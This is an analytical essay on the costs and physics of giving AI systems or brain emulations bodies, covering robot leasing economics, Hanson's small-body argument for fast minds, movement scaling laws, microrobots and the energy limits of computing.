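A heavy agent might write software, working in steps such as changing a file or running a test. Before each step, it rereads its notes and much of the code. Suppose it takes 200 steps an hour, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step. If 95,000 of the tokens it reads are the same as in the previous step, that repeated text is billed at a discount and costs $9.50 an hour. The new text costs $5 and the writing another $5, for a total of about $20 an hour. Without the discount, the total would be $105.

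So an hour of software is not always cheaper than an hour of a robot. The heavy agent costs slightly more than a leased Digit on a 120-hour week, and a team of ten such agents costs ten times as much. But if the heavy agent does eight hours of a programmer's work in one hour, each of those eight hours costs $2.50. If half of its output is useless, the cost rises to $5, plus the time someone spends finding the useless half. A robot has less room to speed up, because it has to move real objects, often near people.

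A more dependable advantage of software is that customers don't have to pay for idle time. A customer who needs only one hour of use a week pays $1.50 a week for the email agent but about $2,060 a week for a leased Digit, because the robot stays at that customer's site whether or not it has work to do. The computers that run the email agent also cost money when idle, but their owner can switch them to another customer within seconds. Several customers could share a robot too, but somebody would have to move it between them or bring the work to it.

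The cost of running a mind in a robot includes both the body and the computing. Agility's lease includes the software Digit needs for its normal work, but may not include a large general model for planning. Using such a model as constantly as the programming agent does would add $20 an hour, more than doubling the hourly cost of a Digit that works 120 hours a week. The robot probably wouldn't need to use it that much, because a smaller model can control its movements while it consults the large one about once a minute. If each request had 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, the large model would cost 90 cents an hour at the same prices. A brain emulation in a robot would also need computing, but nobody can yet say what that would cost.

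A robot and a software instance mostly do different work, so these sums don't show which is the better purchase. A warehouse manager who needs totes moved has to compare Digit with a worker or a conveyor belt. The price of software matters only when software could do the same job, such as counting stock. A robot could walk along the shelves and count, or a software instance could calculate the total from records of what entered and left the building. The software would be much cheaper, but it would miss stolen or misplaced stock.

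### Adding one more

If a suitable computer is free, an operator can usually start another instance of the software in seconds or minutes, and pays only the running cost. Once there are no spare computers, adding instances requires more chips, more electricity and perhaps a new data centre, which can take years.

Each additional Digit costs $150,000 in parts and $15,000 to deliver and install. Sankar points out that the maker has to pay for a leased robot long before the rent covers its cost. At today's parts prices, that takes about 21 months. To build its first 1,000 robots for lease, Agility would need $150 million for parts, unless it could borrow most of the money. Copying the robots' training to more machines costs much less. Robotera had more than 100 robots in over ten sorting centres by the end of May 2026, so it evidently did not need six months of engineering for each robot.

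Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low level. Modern Robotics cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that makers shipped about 16,500 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That is about as many as they made in all of 2025. About 97 percent of the robots shipped that quarter came from China. By comparison, an AI company with enough spare computers could start 16,500 more instances of a model in an afternoon.

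Agility expects to have about 800 of its newest Digits at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Its Oregon factory is designed to make 10,000 a year. Black calls this a stretch goal, because the United States has recently installed only about 37,000 industrial robots of all kinds a year. Agility has to reach that volume to cut its parts cost to $30,000 per robot, but it needs the lower cost to attract enough customers.

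JPMorgan expects much faster growth. It forecasts that American factories will make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoid robots in 2030 and 1.5 million in 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). But most American makers other than Tesla are aiming for only 10,000 to 30,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台*. Even at 30,000 a year each, it would take at least ten such companies to reach the 2030 forecast without Tesla. Tesla plans to deliver its Optimus robot to outside customers from around the end of 2027.

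## Matching the speed of a mind to the size of its body

Digit and most of its competitors are about as tall as a person and move no faster. That suits warehouses and would also suit a mind that thinks at human speed. Hanson expects most ems to think much faster, and he has argued since the early 1990s that a fast mind might want a very small body.

### Hanson's argument for small bodies

A person takes about half a second to reach for a cup. A kilo-em, Hanson's word for an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, would experience that half-second as more than eight minutes. A human-sized body would feel far too slow to it, because its habits of movement would come from a person whose hand arrives almost as soon as the brain sends it.

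Stronger motors could not fix this. A hand that covers a metre in half a second averages two metres a second. To feel normal to a kilo-em, it would have to move at two kilometres a second, almost six times the speed of sound. But an arm a thousandth as long only has to move its hand a millimetre in half a millisecond, which is again two metres a second. The body that feels natural therefore shrinks in proportion to the mind's speed. Hanson estimates that a kilo-em's body would be a millimetre or two tall.

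His earliest version of the calculation ran in the opposite direction, from the height of the body to the speed of the mind. In *Lillipution Uploads*, a message to a nanotechnology mailing list, Hanson (1992) asked how small a skull could be and still hold the computer for a copied brain, if engineers could build computers at the molecular scale. His answer was a person 6.8 millimetres tall. Such a body would be about 266 times shorter than a six-foot person, so it would move about 266 times faster, and the mind would have to run at least that fast to keep up. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine Extropy (1994), he imagined these people living among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises about 260 times a day.

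In his later work, Hanson starts with the speed of the mind. He told io9 that a mind would probably become too inflexible to work after several centuries of experience. A typical office em, he said, might run a thousand times faster than a human so that its career fits into the time the economy takes to double. The two-millimetre body therefore depends partly on a forecast of economic growth. If ems typically ran only a hundred times faster than people, the same reasoning would give them bodies almost two centimetres tall.

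All these heights rely on the 1992 message's assumption that "the periods of typical body motions scale with the body size". Under this assumption, a body half as long takes half as long to make a typical movement. The only reason Hanson gives is that the small body would be made of similar materials. The assumption holds for some movements but not for others.

### What sets the pace of a movement

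If an engineer shrinks a body without changing its proportions or materials, the cross-sectional areas of its muscles and bones decrease with the square of its length, and their masses with the cube.

If strength limits the movement, Hanson's premise holds. A muscle pulls with a force roughly proportional to its cross-section, so the force changes as L² while the mass it has to move changes as L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it changes as 1/L. An arm half as long accelerates twice as hard over half the distance. It reaches the same top speed and finishes in half the time:

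movement time = distance / speed ∝ L

Stiffness leads to the same result. A leg that an actuator shakes back and forth works best near its natural frequency, the rate at which it would vibrate after a tap:

natural frequency = (1/2π) × √(k/m)

Here k is the leg's stiffness and m is its mass. For a leg of length L and fixed proportions, k is proportional to L and m to L³, so the frequency is proportional to √(L/L³), or 1/L. This is why a tuning fork half as long, wide and thick sounds an octave higher.

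Gravity follows a different rule. A leg that swings forward under its own weight is a pendulum, and gravity accelerates small and large pendulums equally. For a weight on a string of length L, one full swing takes:

swing time = 2π × √(L/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A leg's mass is spread along its length, which changes the constant but not the square root. A leg one-sixteenth as long therefore swings only four times faster.

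A kilo-em in a body 1.8 millimetres tall might move its fingers a thousand times faster than a person, but its walking steps would be only about 32 times faster (the square root of 1,000). Each step would therefore seem to the em to take 32 times longer than a step seems to take to a person. An object dropped from the height of its head would reach the floor in about a fiftieth of a second, which would feel like 19 seconds to the em. Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker to such an em. By this calculation it would seem a thousand times weaker than on Earth, whereas the Moon's gravity is only about six times weaker.

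The em would need a body a millionth of human height, about as long as a bacterium, for gravity to swing its legs a thousand times faster than a person's. It would do better to grip the floor or push itself along, as insects do, instead of walking.

### Measurements on small robots

Jayaram, Shum and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling down an insect-size microrobot, HAMR-VI into HAMR-Jr*, tested what happens when a robot shrinks. HAMR-VI is a four-legged robot 4.5 centimetres long, and HAMR-Jr is half that length. Both move their legs with ceramic strips that bend under voltage. The strips can move the legs up and down many times a second, so stiffness affects the motion more than slow, pendulum-like swinging does.

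The available materials did not allow an exact miniature of HAMR-VI, so the researchers halved the length and width of HAMR-Jr's parts but kept their thickness. This made the ceramic strips four times stiffer and left the robot with about a quarter of the original's mass instead of an eighth. From these changes, the researchers predicted that the legs' natural frequency would be 4.24 times higher and each stride a quarter as long, which would make HAMR-Jr about 6 percent faster than HAMR-VI.

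In fact the natural frequencies rose by a factor of less than three. At top speed HAMR-Jr took 200 strides a second, compared with 65 for the larger robot, but it moved a third slower, at 313 millimetres a second compared with 478. High-speed video showed its feet slipping, which the researchers attribute to its low mass. They also suspect that heat from the laser used to make the parts had altered the materials.

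HAMR-Jr's legs moved three times as often as HAMR-VI's, which is more than Hanson's rule requires for a body half as long. But relative to its own length, HAMR-Jr crossed the floor only 1.3 times faster, rather than twice as fast as expected under the rule. A kilo-em in a tiny body could have the same problem. Its limbs might respond as quickly as it liked while it slid about and got little done.

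Two-legged walking depends more on gravity. *The Simplest Walking Robot* (Kyle, Yim and colleagues, 2023) describes Mugatu, a robot made of two rigid halves with a motor between them at the hip and legs about 15 centimetres long. It rocks from side to side on rounded feet, and each rock lifts one foot so that the leg can swing forward. Its top speed was 16 centimetres a second, at 1.5 leg cycles a second. *Zippy* (Man, Narita and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar robot about a sixth of the size, with legs 2.5 centimetres long.

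According to the square-root rule, Zippy's legs should swing about 2.5 times as often as Mugatu's, or 3.7 times a second. Zippy did walk steadily at that frequency, covering about 11 centimetres. The exact match is partly luck, since the researchers tried only six frequencies. The motor's timing shows why gravity mattered. The motor had moved the leg as far as it could go after a tenth of the cycle, and Zippy then had to keep rolling over its foot until halfway through the cycle, when the motor moved the other leg. At a somewhat higher frequency, the robot could not walk straight.

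At 8.3 cycles a second the robot began to skip. Its moving leg hit a mechanical stop, and the robot briefly left the ground. It reached 25 centimetres a second, or ten leg lengths a second, which is faster for its size than any other two-legged robot. Its legs moved 5.5 times as often as Mugatu's, close to the factor of 6.2 that Hanson's rule gives. A small body can apparently avoid much of the limit set by gravity by throwing itself forward instead of waiting to roll. But the two robots have different feet and controllers, and Kyle's team ran Mugatu only at 1.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, so nobody knows whether Mugatu could skip too.

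Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026) dealt with these differences in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* by simulating each design at many sizes, with legs from 2 centimetres to 1.2 metres long. Walking speed scaled with leg length (L) to the power of 0.47 to 0.51, which is close to a square root. Gravity should produce this relationship, because a step that covers a distance proportional to L in a time proportional to √L has a speed proportional to √L.

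The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had already used the pendulum formula to set how often the simulated robots stepped. Their result shows that the robots could walk steadily at that pace and that their steps stayed in proportion, but it can't rule out a faster gait. Zippy's design was also faster than Mugatu's at every size, so speed depends on more than leg length. Oke and colleagues warn that running robots, or robots with springy legs or more motors, may follow other rules. Even the shortest robot legs in the study were more than 20 times as long as a kilo-em's would be.

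### Reflexes from shrews to elephants

A body also has to sense what is happening and respond. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, estimated how long this takes for the fastest reflex that mammals use in walking and running. When a leg muscle stretches, a nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord, where it crosses a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Another nerve then carries the signal back to the muscle, which contracts. More and Donelan combined their own experiments with published measurements of each stage. From the stretch to the muscle's peak force, the reflex takes about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 180 in an elephant.

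The elephant's legs are about a hundred times as long as the shrew's, but its reflex takes only about 17 times as long. Size affects each stage of the reflex differently. Nerve signals travel at nearly the same speed in all mammals, so their travel time grows almost in proportion to leg length, from about 1 millisecond in the shrew to 70 in the elephant. More and Donelan assume that crossing the synapse takes about 0.7 milliseconds in every mammal, because few measurements exist. About 70 percent of the total delay comes from the muscle, whatever the animal's size.

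The reflex time does not include the time it takes to move the leg. *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* estimated the movement time with a computer model in which an animal trips and swings its front leg to a new position. The time increased in proportion to body mass to the power of 0.28, or by a factor of about 48 from shrew to elephant. Strength limits this movement, so it should come closer to Hanson's rule than walking does. It falls short of the full factor of 100 partly because muscle force increases faster with body size than the cross-section rule predicts.

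The table compares these results with the two rules. Each number is how many times faster or more frequent the movement is in the smaller body.

| Larger and smaller body | Movement | Time ∝ L | Time ∝ √L | Observed or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMR-VI and HAMR-Jr | Strides per second | 2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| HAMR-VI and HAMR-Jr | Body lengths per second | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Mugatu and Zippy | Leg cycles, both walking | 6.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
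| Mugatu and Zippy | Leg cycles, Zippy skipping | 6.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Elephant and shrew | Strides per second | 100 | 10 | 7 |
| Elephant and shrew | Reflex | 100 | 10 | 17 |
| Elephant and shrew | Moving a tripped leg | 100 | 10 | 48 |

Hanson's rule works best for limbs moved by actuators or muscles, and worst for a whole body travelling over the ground. It is therefore a better guide to a kilo-em working with its hands at a bench than to one crossing a room.

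The reflex results suggest that a tiny body with nerves and muscles would still react too slowly for a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's. A person shrunk to a thousandth of human height would have a billionth of the mass, and More and Donelan's formula predicts a reflex only about 78 times faster. That body would be far smaller than the smallest mammal, so the number is little more than an illustration. An em in a robot would avoid some of the delay, because its signals would travel much faster through wires than through nerves and its simulated synapses would work a thousand times faster than real ones. But it would still need a replacement for muscles, which cause most of the delay.

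### Whether a fast mind needs a fast body

Shrews and elephants have nerve cells that work at about the same speed, but their bodies move at very different speeds. In *Not so fast* (2018), a news article about the reflex study, More describes the delay at a synapse as one measure of "the time to think". In the time a signal takes to travel along an elephant's leg nerves, it could cross almost a hundred synapses, compared with about one in a shrew. Donelan suspects that small animals therefore rely on bodies that steady themselves without help from the nervous system, while large ones predict what will happen and adjust in advance. Both animals move well even though neither has a brain matched to its body in Hanson's sense.

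It may even help to have a mind that is too fast for its body. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) modelled two ways an animal could move its leg after a trip. It could keep sensing the leg's position and correcting it, or carry out a plan without checking the position. For a one-kilogram animal, continuous correction took 199 milliseconds and the fastest possible plan took 62. The leg is in the air for only about 148 milliseconds at a sprint, so the corrections would come too late, as they would at every other size modelled. The muscles were strong enough to move the leg faster, but because information about its position arrived late, stronger corrections would have made it swing out of control.

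A faster mind would have newer information. In the one-kilogram animal, nerves and synapses account for roughly a quarter of the total delay. If they took no time, and the correction time fell in proportion to the delay, the leg would be in place after about 150 milliseconds, roughly when the foot has to land. This rough calculation from a simple model suggests that an em that thought faster than an animal of the same size could recover from a trip sooner, though perhaps not soon enough at a sprint.

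The main argument against such a mismatch is that a fast mind wastes computing while it waits for a slow body. A kilo-em that spends an hour guiding a human-sized robot uses about a thousand times as much computing as an em at human speed. It is usually cheapest to use the slower em. A kilo-em could also slow down, and Hanson expects ems to be able to change speed by changing hardware.

An em that slows down falls behind its faster colleagues. While a kilo-em spent one hour at human speed, its colleagues would get through a thousand hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. Hanson made this point in 1992, when he wrote that very fast uploads could seldom spare the time to slow down enough to experience an ordinary body. This is a good argument against occasional visits to a slow body, but it matters much less for an em that does physical work all the time, since it can live at human speed among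 colleagues who do the same. In the same message, Hanson suggested that a million slower minds would often be more useful than one extremely fast one.

A kilo-em could also start its hand moving towards the cup, leave a simple program to guide the movement, and spend the next eight minutes of its own time answering letters. People already do something similar when they leave a washing machine to run. An em with a human's ability to concentrate might find it tiring to be interrupted for every movement, but it could leave longer sequences of movements to the program as it came to trust the program more.

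Hanson told io9 that ems running small, fast systems such as nano-factories would have to be fast, while those running supertankers could be slow. He also said that robot bodies would have sizes and shapes suited to their tasks. On this view, the job determines the size of the machine and the machine determines the speed of the mind, so a fast mind doesn't always get a small body. This seems a better guide to what employers would buy than the argument from natural control, because a supertanker has to be large enough for its cargo however fast its captain thinks.

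A fast mind in a small body makes the most sense when the work is small-scale and fast, or when an em has to handle objects while keeping up with colleagues who think as fast as it does. The objects would have to be small too, and the robot would need enough power and computing on board or nearby.

### When the body waits for the mind

Running an em faster would speed up its thoughts and its reactions by the same factor. Today's models have no single speed that sets both. A large language model typically writes tens of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. But the model first has to process the question, and many models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds. Engineers call the delay between an event and the response to it latency.

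For a model in a robot, latency often matters more than writing speed. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan a movement that a person would have made in one or two. Its robot arm had to wait for the model to finish planning, whereas an em might have to wait for its hand to reach the cup.

A robot can safely wait for a large model to respond when the cup in front of it isn't moving, but a robot that trips will hit the floor in about a second. Engineers therefore use a small, fast controller for balance and the large model to choose goals. The robot Zippy has no balance controller. Its motor follows a fixed rhythm without sensing how the robot is moving, and its rounded feet keep it upright. Donelan suspects that a shrew's body keeps the animal upright in a similar way.

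A smaller body would make the mismatch worse. At top speed, HAMR-Jr takes 200 strides and covers 14 times its own length in one second. If its model took one second to recognise an obstacle, the robot would probably have hit it already. A large model that makes each decision itself is therefore better suited to big, slow machines such as cranes and ships. Smaller models and faster chips can reduce latency, which may make quicker machines practical. Meanwhile, a model loses little by having a slow body, because its computers can serve other users while the crane turns.

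## What very small robots can and cannot do

A body that felt natural to a kilo-em would be about two millimetres tall. Shrinking a body that far changes more than its speed, because weight, strength and energy supply shrink at different rates. Engineers have already built robots near this size and others much smaller, which provide some evidence about what a tiny body could do for an artificial mind.

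### Strength, energy and surfaces

Imagine a person 1.8 metres tall who weighs 70 kilograms, and a body a thousandth as tall with the same proportions and materials. The small body has a billionth of the volume, so it weighs 70 millionths of a gram. Its muscles have a millionth of the cross-section, so they pull with a millionth of the force. Strength therefore falls more slowly than weight:

strength / weight ∝ L² / L³ = 1/L

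If the person can carry one other person, the small body can carry a thousand bodies like itself. But together they weigh only 70 milligrams, about as much as three grains of rice.

Wind pushes on a body's surface, so its force also shrinks more slowly than weight. Hanson notes that winds would seem stronger to a kilo-em. A breeze would push the small body a thousand times harder, relative to its weight, than it pushes a person. Wet surfaces would cause more trouble. Water's surface pulls on whatever touches it with a force that depends on the length of the line of contact. The pull along two millimetres is about 200 times the small body's weight, so a single drop could hold it in place.

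Very small robots also have to swim differently, because drag stops them almost as soon as they stop pushing. "If you're small enough, pushing on water is like pushing through tar," the roboticist Marc Miskin says in Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025). He adds that tiny arms and legs break easily and are hard to build.

The energy in a battery changes with its volume, as L³. Suppose that small and large limbs move at the same speed, as Hanson's argument assumes. The power they need is force times speed, so it changes as L², and the time a full battery lasts changes as L:

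running time = energy / power ∝ L³ / L² = L

If a human-sized robot worked for eight hours on one charge, its two-millimetre copy would work for 29 seconds. A kilo-em would experience those 29 seconds as eight hours, but somebody would have to recharge the robot about 125 times an hour. A very small robot does better by taking energy from its surroundings. The light that falls on it, for example, decreases only with the square of its length.

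### Material, access and numbers

Small bodies need very little material for the force they produce. A million of the two-millimetre bodies could together lift as much as one person can, and would weigh 70 grams in total. Getting a million bodies to grip the same crate would be very difficult, so this saving matters more for work that consists of many small jobs, such as pollinating flowers or examining cells.

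Very small robots can also reach places that larger ones cannot. Hogg (2023), in *Chemical Power for Swarms of Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels*, considers robots two micrometres across, which could pass through the body's narrowest blood vessels. Nobody has built one. Diagnosing or treating individual cells all over the body within a few hours would take billions of them, but together they would weigh only tens to hundreds of milligrams. They would get power by combining glucose and oxygen from the blood.

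Robots that work in parallel may have to share one energy supply. By Hogg's calculation, ten billion robots using oxygen from a person's blood would get an average of 460 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) each. They would add 9 watts of heat to the roughly 100 watts that a resting person produces. A trillion robots would still weigh only several grams, but each would get an average of 120 picowatts. Together they would add 240 watts of heat and use up the oxygen in the blood before the blood returned to the lungs. They could avoid this by limiting their oxygen use, but then they would have even less power.

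### The Penn and Michigan robot

*Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot that is much larger than Hogg's but still barely visible. Teams at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan released the paper as a preprint in March 2025, and *Science Robotics* published it that December. The robot is a piece of silicon about 210 micrometres wide, 340 long and 50 thick. It has solar cells, temperature sensors, a processor, memory and four sets of electrodes. According to both universities, it was the smallest fully programmable robot in the world.

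The robot has no moving parts and works only in liquid. Its processor puts a voltage across the electrodes, which drives a small current through the liquid. Charged particles move and drag water with them, and the flow carries the robot. It goes straight, turns on the spot or follows an arc, depending on which electrodes are positive. It typically covers 3 to 5 micrometres a second, so it needs one to two minutes to travel its own length. Penn Engineering gives a top speed of one body length a second, but that is roughly a hundred times faster than the speeds Lassiter and colleagues measured.

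The whole robot runs on about 100 nanowatts (billionths of a watt), of which propulsion uses about 60. A smartwatch needs about 100,000 times as much power as the robot's computer, according to the University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks*. A blue light-emitting diode (LED) powers the robot by shining on the solar cells that cover most of it. An ordinary battery the size of the entire robot would last about 20 hours at this power, whereas the robots can swim for months under the LED.

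An operator programs the robot by flashing a second LED. The first flashes are a passcode, and the robot stores the flashes that follow as instructions. The passcode prevents random flickers from changing the program. One passcode works for every robot in the dish and another works only for robots of one type, so the operator can give different groups different tasks. Once programmed, the robot can run without further instructions.

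The memory holds 32 instructions of 11 bits each and 16 numbers of 8 bits, and the processor holds four more numbers. That makes 512 bits, about enough for 64 letters of text. Denser memory would leak too much current for such a small power supply. The designers therefore created single instructions that carry out whole tasks. One takes a temperature reading, for example, and another moves the robot for a chosen number of cycles. The equipment outside the robot also stores a longer program and sends it in parts.

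The researchers tested the robot with two temperature tasks. In the first, they put robots in a cooled bath and let it warm to room temperature. Each robot measured the temperature and reported it by switching some of its electrodes back and forth in a coded pattern, which made the robot wiggle. The researchers filmed the wiggles through a microscope and decoded them. The reports agreed with readings from an ordinary electronic thermometer in the bath, and the robot could detect differences of 0.2 degrees Celsius.

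In the second task, the robot had to find warmer water. Its program compared each temperature reading with the previous one. If the water was colder, the robot swam in an arc, and if it was warmer, the robot turned on the spot. When the researchers cooled the area around it, the robot swam until it reached a warmer region and then went back to turning. When they reversed the temperature difference, it swam the other way.

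This behaviour takes very little intelligence. Lassiter and colleagues point out that other microrobots have followed gradients without a computer, because their materials respond directly to the surroundings. But a computer lets the same robot report temperatures in one experiment and look for warmth in the next.

The robots the researchers used cost somewhat under a dollar each. The price both universities give, a penny each, is the researchers' estimate for mass production. The robots also need light and a suitable liquid, and the researchers mostly used very dilute hydrogen peroxide in plastic dishes. To measure the temperature of living cells, they suggest keeping the robots in a separate bath above the cells, where the cells' heat can reach them.

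### Robots the size of insects

A robot that weighs about a gram can carry its own battery, but the battery makes up much of that weight. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a flying robot that weighs 984 milligrams, more than half of it battery and circuits. It stayed in the air for over four minutes on 0.4 watts. When it measured and controlled its own altitude, it used about 0.63 watts, which would drain the battery in around two minutes. At full power, its wings can lift almost twice its weight, which in principle leaves 0.87 grams for a payload, though carrying one would shorten the flight. Its four wing units share one drive signal, so it can climb and descend but cannot steer.

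*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that carries its own sensors and computer but gets its power through a wire. The sensors and computer let it hover or fly a set path without outside cameras tracking it. Its wings need about 2 watts, and carrying batteries and their electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, about as much as the robot weighs now. In a 30-second flight, a person with a joystick guided the robot past obstacles and landed it on a sunflower, while a desktop computer did the calculations. When the onboard computer did the calculations instead, the robot hovered for ten seconds.

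Helicopters may be better at carrying that weight. In *A Stable Coin-sized Helicopter Design with Enough Lift for Autonomy*, Johnson, Arroyos and Donahoe (2026) describe a helicopter whose rotor can lift 3.5 times the vehicle's total weight of 1.2 grams. That figure includes an estimate for the power electronics, and the helicopter has not yet flown with everything on board.

Other designers leave the battery out. ZME Science's *The world’s smallest flying robot* describes a 21-milligram flyer that runs on an external magnetic field. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* lists others that use radio waves, sunlight, or light about three times as strong as sunlight. These robots have no wires, but they can fly only within reach of their external power source.

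Robots that don't have to hold themselves in the air last longer. *An Autonomous Subgram SMA-Based Swimmer* (Trygstad, Gonçalves and Pérez-Arancibia, 2026) describes a small robot that floats on the surface and uses less than a quarter of the power of Lu's flyer. It swam for 18 minutes, long enough to cover about 24 metres. *An Insect-Scale Untethered Piezoelectric Robot with Multiple Biomimetic Features* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler that carried 180 grams, more than eight times its own weight. It moved faster with this load than with 30 grams because its foot slipped less. But two wheels supported much of the weight on smooth glass, so the result is weak evidence of how much such a robot could lift.

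| Robot | Weight | Battery | Running time | Payload | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, flyer | 0.98 g | 0.35 g | 4 minutes, or 2 with altitude control | 0.87 g in principle | Commands by Bluetooth |
| Hsiao and colleagues, flyer | 1.29 g | None (power by wire) | Flights of up to 30 seconds | 0.24 g of sensors and computer | Joystick or set path |
| Trygstad and colleagues, swimmer | 0.90 g | 0.51 g | 18 minutes | None reported | Set heading |
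| Li and colleagues, crawler | 20.9 g | 1.9 g | 15 minutes | 180 g | Remote control |

Very small batteries can deliver even less usable energy than their volume suggests. The swimmer stopped with about half its charge unused, probably because its motors drew so much current that the battery's voltage briefly fell too low for the circuits. The crawler had the same problem, and with a battery of twice the capacity it ran for 70 minutes instead of 15.

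### Why a large mind does not fit

A cubic centimetre of battery stores about 2 kilojoules. A computer that uses 10 watts, around half as much as a human brain, would empty it in a few minutes:

2,000 joules / 10 watts = 200 seconds

A single data-centre chip for large AI models uses several hundred watts. Petrol stores about 17 times as much energy per cubic centimetre as the battery. Even with a perfect engine, a cubic centimetre of petrol would run the 10-watt computer for less than an hour.

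The two-millimetre body has a volume of 0.07 cubic millimetres. If all of it were battery, it would store about 0.14 joules, enough to run the 10-watt computer for 14 milliseconds. If that computer could run an em at human speed, a kilo-em would need about a thousand times the power. It would drain the battery in 14 microseconds and do the same 14 milliseconds' worth of thinking as the human-speed em.

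A wire or a beam of light could supply more power, but the heat would still have to escape through the robot's surface, which is only about two square millimetres. At 10 watts, that surface would have to give off nearly a tenth as much heat per square millimetre as the surface of the sun.

More efficient computers would need less power, but physics sets a limit for the ordinary kind. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

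minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the result is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Penn and Michigan robot's 100 nanowatts could therefore pay for at most:

10⁻⁷ watts / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ erasures a second

A common guess is that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Most operations in ordinary logic erase at least one bit. An AND gate, for example, turns two inputs into one output, which usually doesn't determine the inputs. On 100 nanowatts, even a perfect ordinary computer would fall short of that rate by a factor of about 30, or by much more if each operation erased many bits. But guesses about the brain vary by a factor of a hundred or more, so this calculation alone doesn't rule out an em running on 100 nanowatts.

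Real chips are much further from doing it. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy circuit design, each switching event in a standard chip uses about a million times Landauer's minimum. At that rate, 100 nanowatts would power about 35 million switching events a second, and multiplying two numbers can take hundreds or thousands of such events.

A trained model would not fit either. A small language model might have a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At 4 bits each, they would need about eight million times the robot's memory. Writing one token would take about two billion arithmetic operations. At a picojoule each, roughly what the best data-centre chips achieve, those operations would use five and a half hours of the robot's power.

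Lassiter and colleagues expect that a more advanced manufacturing process could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold, enough for programs of a few thousand lines. This would allow more complicated behaviour, but the memory would still be tens of thousands of times too small for the language model.

However, a small mind can do a lot in a small body. A fruit fly has about 140,000 nerve cells, and it can find food and land on a leaf in the wind. The calculations leave plenty of room for better insect-sized minds, but not for an em or a large language model.

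### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. Reversible circuits avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards and recover the inputs. Hanson assumes that ems will run on such hardware and use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed.

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by putting electric charge on a wire. To change the 1 to a 0, it lets the charge drain away, and the energy becomes heat. A reversible chip can instead raise the voltage gradually and later guide the charge back to the power supply. For a wire with capacitance C and resistance R, charged to a voltage V, the energy lost in charging is approximately:

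sudden charging: ½CV²

gradual charging over a time t: (RC/t) × CV²

The second formula holds when t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long then cuts the loss to a tenth. *RENESIS* explains why this saving requires reversible logic. The circuit can recover the charge only if it can undo the computation that put it there. When an ordinary chip erases a bit, it therefore loses the full switching energy, not just Landauer's tiny minimum.

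Reversible chips are at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the London start-up Vaire Computing has built a test chip, Ice River, that reuses part of its electrical energy. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* puts the saving at around 30 percent. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, the company kept the logic on its first chip simple, using circuits such as adders, and planned to focus on logic in its second. The software described in *RENESIS* converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and calculates whether the energy saved outweighs the extra circuitry.

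Laboratory devices have come much closer to Landauer's limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder that lost 24 kT per junction, or about 35 times Landauer's minimum at its operating temperature. But superconducting circuits must be kept extremely cold, and a two-millimetre robot has no room for the cooling equipment. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes simulations in which tiny magnetic switches reached the limit, provided the erasure was slow.

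A computer that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second on 100 nanowatts could use only 10⁻²² joules for each, about a thirtieth of Landauer's minimum. Cutting an ordinary chip's energy use by 30 percent would still leave it hundreds of thousands of times above the minimum.

Reversible computing also suits a tiny body poorly. It saves the most energy when each circuit works slowly, so a fast mind would need many more circuits working at once. These circuits also need extra wires and memory to keep the information that an ordinary chip would erase. A data centre has room for the added hardware, but a body the size of a grain of sand does not. If reversible chips become practical, they will probably make minds cheaper to run in data centres long before they allow minds to fit inside tiny robots.

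### Directing a small body from elsewhere

The part of a small robot's mind that requires knowledge and judgement can run outside its body, wherever there is enough power and cooling. The flying robot that landed on the sunflower needs a control program that runs hundreds of times a second, but that program is so simple that it uses about a quarter of one processor core on a 7-milligram chip. A person chose the robot's route with a joystick, and Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a program doing that job would have to make only one or two decisions a second.

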